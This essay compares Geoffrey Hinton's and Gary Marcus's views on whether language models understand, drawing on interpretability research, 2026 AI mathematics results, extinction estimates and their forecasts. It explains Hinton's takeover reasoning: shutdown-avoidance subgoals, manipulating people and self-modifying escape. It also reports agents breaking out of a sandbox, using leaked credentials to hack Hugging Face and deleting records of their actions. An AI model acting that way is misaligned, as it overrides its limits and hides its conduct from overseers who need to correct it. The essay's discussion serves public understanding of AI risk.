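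Marcus's view implied that such failures would persist until developers built in symbols or world models. In the best models they have mostly disappeared, at least in contest mathematics. Still, Gemini scored 99% on one set of problems when the text snaked across the page and 65% when it snaked down, a difference in layout that would hardly matter to a person working with a pencil.

### Inside the networks

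If Hinton is right, large models should contain bigger versions of the units in his family-trees network. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for them in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They built a more readable stand-in for the model from 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, and traced how the features activated one another. Then they altered features in the real model to see if the output changed as expected.

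Researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had merely memorized the sentence wouldn't have done that. But they also found a shortcut that led to the answer without the intermediate step, so the model was using both reasoning and recall.

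Another prompt asked for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" were already active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When researchers suppressed those features, the line ended in "habit" instead. Although the model still produced one token at a time, it had chosen the last word of the line before writing the rest.

These results are very close to what Hinton's account predicts, but they are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found planned rhymes in only about half of the poems.

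Some results fit Marcus's view better. In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) discussed a model that other researchers had trained on 50 million arithmetic examples. It got about 85% of five-digit multiplications right and did worse on larger numbers. He concluded that LLMs generalize by similarity and never learn the procedure itself. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates the size of the sum while another works out the last digit exactly, and together they give 95. This is more sophisticated than recalling a memorized answer, but it isn't the method taught in school. When asked how it got the answer, however, Claude describes the school method of carrying the one. That supports Marcus's warning that a model's statements about itself may be imitations of what people say.

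Anthropic also found a mechanism behind some confabulations. By default, Claude says that it doesn't know, but features that respond to familiar names switch this default off. This can happen even when the model has little information about the person, and it then makes something up. When the researchers artificially activated these features for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, Claude said that he played chess. A similar failure to detect that it lacked information may explain why a model claimed that Marcus had a pet chicken.

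The strongest experiment on Marcus's side is in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network of the same type as an LLM on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. It became almost perfect at this, even for solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, to see if it had picked up Newton's law, which makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The formula that best fitted the network's answers made no physical sense, in one case depending on the cosine of the cosine of a mass, and it was different for each sample of solar systems.

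This directly challenges the argument that very good prediction requires understanding, because the network predicted about as well as possible without learning the law that governs the planets' motion.

But Kepler could also predict orbits without Newton's law, and few would say that he understood nothing about them. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in a simplified form and traced part of the failure to the first team's use of thousands of separate tokens for positions, which removed the information that neighbouring positions were close together. The new team used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep errors from accumulating. When their network was given only the last two positions, its internal activity encoded the force, which is Newton's description. When it was given 100 earlier positions, it predicted better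 and encoded the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, which is Kepler's description.

The result partly supports both men. The network found real structure without anyone giving it symbols or equations, as Hinton would expect. But it found Newton's law only after its designers restricted the information available to it, and training it to predict well pushed it away from that law. Marcus has long argued that learning systems need some built-in structure, although he usually proposes much more than these designers used. These networks also learned only from simulated orbits, whereas a chatbot has been trained on physics textbooks and can state Newton's law.

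### The mathematics of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026) that OpenAI withdrew three of them over a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The Xena Project noted in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

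On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns linear operators, which turn each vector in a space into another vector. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions (more than one), every such operator maps at least one line into itself. For decades mathematicians had asked whether something similar holds in a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles still make sense. They wanted to know whether every bounded operator, meaning one that stretches vectors by no more than some fixed factor, maps some smaller closed subspace into itself, other than the one that contains only zero. Claude's paper constructs a bounded operator that has no such subspace. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the site Matemáticas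 y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

A model can't regurgitate a proof that nobody has written. Even if it recombined known techniques, mathematicians do that too. If "pastiche" is defined broadly enough to include an original counterexample, the word no longer distinguishes copying from reasoning. The view that the models just regurgitate, which Hinton called stupid in May, is now very hard to defend.

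The results are much weaker evidence about reliability. Progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems is remarkable for open problems, but that figure doesn't show how many confident, wrong proofs the model wrote for the others. Mathematicians also have good ways of catching a wrong proof, while everyday advice, such as advice about pizza, doesn't get a comparable check.

The results also don't settle what "understand" means. Marcus's deep understanding includes causes and people as well as abstractions. The test he described to Hoffmann is to watch a new film and explain why the characters acted as they did or why a line was funny. Proving a result about an operator on a Hilbert space doesn't require explaining anyone's motives. A correct proof also doesn't show that the model reached it as a human mathematician would, which is the stronger of Hinton's two claims.

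Marcus had already offered another explanation for the models' progress in June 2026, when he claimed that the software around them is built from the symbolic parts he had been advocating. He had taken a similar position in 2023, writing that a hybrid of some sort might succeed but that LLMs alone were stuck.

The claim is largely right about today's products. Chatbots run code and call search engines, and a proof checker is a clear example of symbolic software. Such systems are neurosymbolic in the broad sense, and Marcus deserves credit for recommending the combination when it was unfashionable.

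But it supports Marcus's advice better than it supports his view of the networks. A proof checker can confirm that each step follows from the last, but it can't determine which operator to build. According to the account of the invariant subspace proof, the model found the argument and checkers were used afterwards. Developers may well have used checkers in training too, in which case symbolic software helped teach the network. Even then, the network learned to do the reasoning, which Marcus had earlier claimed networks of this kind couldn't do. People also work better with a calculator or a proof assistant, and nobody takes that as a sign that they don't understand mathematics.

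Marcus's claim also narrows his disagreement with Hinton. Hinton holds that a network can learn to reason without built-in symbols, which is compatible with giving the network tools. Researchers could test how much the tools contribute by giving one model the same unsolved problems with and without them. If the model found few proofs without the tools, Marcus would have a strong case that the symbolic parts matter most. If it found nearly as many as with them, the tools would mainly be useful for catching mistakes.

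## How they differ on the danger, and how their forecasts have fared

Hinton's fear of AI follows from his belief that it understands. In the *60 Minutes* transcript that Downes reproduced, he ends by saying that "these things do understand" and that people therefore need to think hard about what happens next. Marcus also expects AI to do a great deal of harm, but partly because he thinks it doesn't understand. He considers human extinction very unlikely any time soon.

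### Hinton's route from understanding to takeover

Hinton expects AI systems to become smarter than people, partly because they can share what they learn. Copies of a network have the same weights, so each copy can study different material and pass on the resulting changes. In Confino (2024), *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man*, he contrasts this with the long and painful process of teaching another person quantum mechanics. Confino traces Hinton's alarm to a chatbot that correctly explained why a joke Hinton had made up was funny.

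A smarter system wouldn't need a malicious owner to become dangerous. In September 2026, the month he briefed US senators, Hinton argued that an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", according to Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. A subgoal is a step towards another goal, as getting to the airport is a step towards a holiday. An AI agent can't finish its task if somebody switches it off, so staying on is a useful subgoal for almost any task, and so is gaining more control. Hinton says that present systems mainly pursue whatever goal people give them, not people's well-being.

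Pelley asked Hinton why people couldn't just turn off a malevolent system. Hinton answered that it would persuade them not to, because it would have learned manipulation from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli. He also worried that AI systems might escape control by writing code to modify themselves.

The step from intelligence to wanting control is the most disputed. LeCun has argued that the smartest don't always dominate and that people will go on setting AI's goals. Marcus had relied on LeCun's support over understanding, but on this point he is closer to Hinton. In *p(doom)* (2023), he agreed that intelligence needn't bring dominance, but called LeCun's argument circular because it assumes that designers will succeed in making AI submissive. He wrote that they are obviously trying to, and that what matters is whether they can. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that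 a superintelligent AI would kill everyone by default, which Marcus considered possible but far from proven.

Hinton himself proposes giving AI "maternal instincts", an idea he repeated at a New York conference in 2026, according to the Taiwanese site TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026). A baby gets its way with a mother who is far more intelligent, and Hinton sees this as the best model for people living with smarter machines. The advantage is that people wouldn't have to outwit the machines, but nobody knows how to carry out the proposal. Training rewards what a system does, so a system could learn to sound caring without putting people first when it matters. Marcus's warnings about mimicry therefore apply here even if Hinton is right about understanding.

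### Estimates of extinction

In December 2024 Hinton put the risk at 10 to 20% within thirty years. Most news reports took him to mean human extinction, but JLW Newsletter (2026) calls the outcome a catastrophe and quotes him on the chance of AI "taking over", which people could survive. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) makes the same point about "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for such estimates, which some people use only for extinction and others also use for lesser disasters.

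Hinton returned to the subject on the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, had said the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was more than 10%. Hinton thought 10% was not an unreasonable estimate, according to the Chinese site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). He had once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thought it might be 10 or less.

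If the risk is spread evenly, the new figure of 10% over ten years implies a higher yearly risk than the old one of 10 to 20% over thirty years. The old figure works out to between 0.35% and 0.74% a year, and the new one to about 1.05%, which is 1.4 to 3 times as much. Hinton hasn't offered this calculation, and he doesn't claim that the risk is spread evenly.

He also said on *Newsnight* that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, but that it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%. These statements don't fit together well, because if nobody can estimate the risk, we have as much reason to distrust a figure of 10% as to distrust anyone who is sure the risk is tiny.

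Nobody can score these estimates yet. If people are still here in 2054, that outcome will fit both a 15% and a 1% forecast of extinction, since both rated survival more likely. A forecaster can build a record from hundreds of predictions about ordinary events, but extinction can happen only once, and nobody would survive to score the forecasts.

### Why Marcus worries about machines that don't understand

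Marcus told the news agency AFP that the existential threats might be "overblown", as The Star's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023) reports. In his essay on p(doom), he argued that people are resourceful and live all over the globe, so killing every one of them would be hard even for someone who was trying. He gave no figure for the chance of extinction, saying only that it was neither 0 nor 100%, and he admitted that his failure to imagine a convincing scenario didn't prove there wasn't one.

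Marcus was much more worried about catastrophe, which he defined as an incident that kills perhaps 1% or more of the population, or at least about 80 million people. By his count, Covid had killed about 0.1%. In one of his scenarios, which doesn't require superintelligent AI, criminals betting on a fall in share prices use AI to shut down the American power grid, the United States wrongly blames Russia, and the conflict escalates into war. He wrote that he worried more about "the overapplication of mediocre AI", such as putting language models in charge of military strategy, than about an AI smart enough to catch its own errors.

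The day after Hinton's *Newsnight* interview, Marcus published *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), telling readers not to worry about Coxon's warning that humanity might be gone in five years. He defended Coxon against personal attacks but complained that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made the real risks worse. He and Hinton did not quite contradict each other, since a 10% chance within ten years is compatible with a very small one by 2030, but they disagreed about whether talk of extinction helps. Hinton hopes that a shared interest in survival will lead governments to cooperate.

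Marcus argued in the *60 Minutes* column that machines can be dangerous even if they don't understand, because harm depends on what a system does. He thought Hinton was "totally right" about manipulation, and added that a model doesn't have to understand Machiavelli if it parrots the right bits. He also agreed with Hinton about self-written code, but thought machines could escape control either because they are smarter than us or "simply because they don't really know what it is they are doing."

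The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar argument in a 2022 reply to Marcus. If a future GPT killed everyone, he argued, they would be just as dead even if alien archaeologists later concluded that it had no true intelligence and was only matching patterns from the careers of Alexander the Great and Caesar.

In August 2026 reports emerged that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Some had tried to delete records of their actions. In a PBS interview by Brangham and Norris (2026), *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, Marcus called this alarming but blamed OpenAI for weak monitoring and poor sandboxing, which should keep a program under test off the internet. He said the agents were "not actually that smart" and wouldn't understand if they were just told not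 to steal credentials.

But he also read out a message in which an agent wrote that it was using leaked tokens, a kind of login credential, and that its attack was "arguably unauthorized". This doesn't fit his explanation well, because the system had connected what it was doing with a rule against it and carried on anyway. That looks more like Hinton's danger, in which a system pursues its goal at the expense of everything else, than like a failure to grasp the instruction. The message doesn't prove understanding either, since a model can learn to write such sentences from security reports. In either case, Marcus is right that OpenAI should have had a monitor that stopped an agent when it wrote that its next step was unauthorized.

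### Letters and laws

The two men's signatures in 2023 reflect these priorities. In March an open letter called on AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Marcus signed it, but Hinton, who was still at Google, did not. In May a one-sentence statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it and Marcus did not.

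Marcus and Hinton are closer on regulation. PBS News' *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development* (2026) reports that President Trump met technology executives on 29 September 2026 and announced an accord under which the leading companies would police themselves. That evening, Marcus gave the *PBS News Hour* an interview headlined *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). The discussion covered independent evaluators for AI and warnings he considers misguided, according to PBS News Hour Classroom's lesson plan *Should AI companies be allowed to 'self-regulate'?* (2026).

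In August, Marcus called for industry standards that change with the technology, as in finance, and for criminal liability when companies ignore them and cause harm. In early October he warned that AI would lead to deaths and that the White House's safety frameworks were insufficient, according to Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. Hinton also wants regulation, but he emphasizes agreements between countries more. He told *Newsnight* that governments share an interest in preventing AI from replacing people, so they will eventually work together, though perhaps not in time. Marcus's measures would also be useful against the danger Hinton describes, because monitoring an agent helps whether the risk comes from its intelligence or its confusion.

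### Hinton's forecasts

Hinton's best-known forecast failed. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should "stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He then said it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still employ many radiologists. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

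Marcus brought up Hinton's radiology forecast in his 2023 column and said machines had replaced no radiologists. Downes replied that Hinton could hardly be blamed for misjudging the economics of American health care, and pointed out that regulators had cleared almost 400 radiology algorithms by January 2023. The algorithms show that Hinton saw the technical trend early, but the career advice he gave was bad. Training a radiologist in the United States takes at least nine years after college, so a student who ignored him in 2016 would have qualified around 2025, into a profession that was still hiring. Hinton had generalized from one task, reading scans, to the whole job, which, as Marcus noted, also includes making sense of case files and notes.

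The other dated forecast is from *60 Minutes* in October 2023, when Hinton said that "in five years' time it may well be able to reason better than us". Its deadline is therefore October 2028. At the time, Marcus replied only by reminding him of the radiologists. The forecast looks much stronger now that AI has settled mathematical problems that people had failed to settle for decades. But it's still vague, because "may well" allows for either outcome and "us" could mean an average adult or the best mathematicians alive. If it covers every kind of reasoning, including about other people and unfamiliar practical situations, success in mathematics won't be enough to confirm it.

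### Marcus's lists of failures

Marcus has pointed out what current models can't do more often than he has predicted what future ones won't do. He published lists of simple questions that GPT-2 got wrong, and later, with Davis, questions that GPT-3 got wrong. Alexander noticed that most of these flaws quickly disappeared in later versions, and predicted the same for the image generator DALL-E.

Marcus conceded that the probability of a correct answer on any given example had gone up, but he thought the newer versions still had the same basic flaw of not building cognitive models of the world. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4. Alexander declined the bet because he expected them to succeed.

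Alexander objected that the errors didn't show a limit. GPT-3, with about 100 billion weights, did better than GPT-2, which had about a billion. He asked why, if each generation solves more of the problems, the improvement should stop short of human level. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%. One child is a small sample, but five-year-olds presumably have a model of the world, so the result shows that failing such questions doesn't prove a mind lacks one.

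Marcus's lists of model errors were accurate, but they have held up badly as evidence that scaling had reached a dead end, since later models solved most of the problems without the redesign he recommended. His claim about the underlying flaw is hard to evaluate because he set no deadline and didn't specify how few errors would refute it, so any new mistake seems to confirm it. Alexander took more of a risk by giving a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. That forecast isn't due yet.

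### Diminishing returns

In March 2022 Marcus published an essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He told Hoffmann that he had coined the phrase "diminishing returns" there, and that the big companies' latest training runs were not giving the results they had expected. He was still making the case at a conference in October 2025, where he said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had seduced people with talk of "scaling laws", according to *Govern or Be Governed* (Zuckerman, 2025). These formulas relate a model's prediction error to its size and the amount of data and computing power used in training.

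The claim can mean two things. The first is that adding text and weights brings smaller and smaller gains. That is plausible, and the scaling laws imply it, because each further reduction in error takes a larger increase in resources. Developers have also turned to other methods, such as rewarding models for correct solutions and letting them reason at length before they answer.

The other meaning, and the natural one for a "wall", is that progress based on deep learning would soon stall, which was wrong. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) discusses its author's mid-January predictions about AI. She predicted the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people, and by early March that prediction already seemed too conservative. By August she was also reconsidering her prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into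 a top mathematics journal, though that case turned out to be less clear-cut.

Marcus himself told PBS in August that the systems were "getting stronger and more powerful". He credited loops that make them try again until they get something right, and said that language models were no longer the only core technology. This fits his view that scaling alone wouldn't be enough, but it largely contradicts the warning that the field was about to get stuck.

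The same difficulty affects some of his predictions for 2029, which Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* lists with odds from a small prediction market. One is that "pure LLMs" will still hallucinate. If every leading system uses tools by then, the prediction could come true without applying to anything people use.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus has also been willing to bet money on his views. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk over his expectations for AI, but Musk never took up the offer.

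Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did agree to a bet with Marcus, on 30 December 2024. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks and leave the verdict to a panel of judges. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. In an ordinary bet, those odds would make sense for Brundage only if he was at least 91% sure of winning.

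Four of the tasks are things one might expect of ordinary adults:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer questions about a new novel, beyond what the text literally states
- write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours

Two of the tasks require an expert's skill: writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The other four are writing a Pulitzer-caliber book, writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, making a paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discovery, and translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

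The bet is still open. In January 2025, long before the results of 2026, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The proof task now looks achievable. Marcus and Brundage clarified that an AI would pass by translating 20 out of 20 papers from different areas, using only theorems already in formal libraries or close to them. Many of OpenAI's October manuscripts came with checkable code, although translating other people's proofs is a somewhat different task.

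Brundage loses if AI fails at more than two of the tasks, so it must manage at least one of the book, the screenplay and the discovery. The discovery is probably his best chance, because AI has already solved famous problems with little human help. The judges would have to decide whether solving an old mathematical problem counts as a paradigm-shifting scientific discovery.
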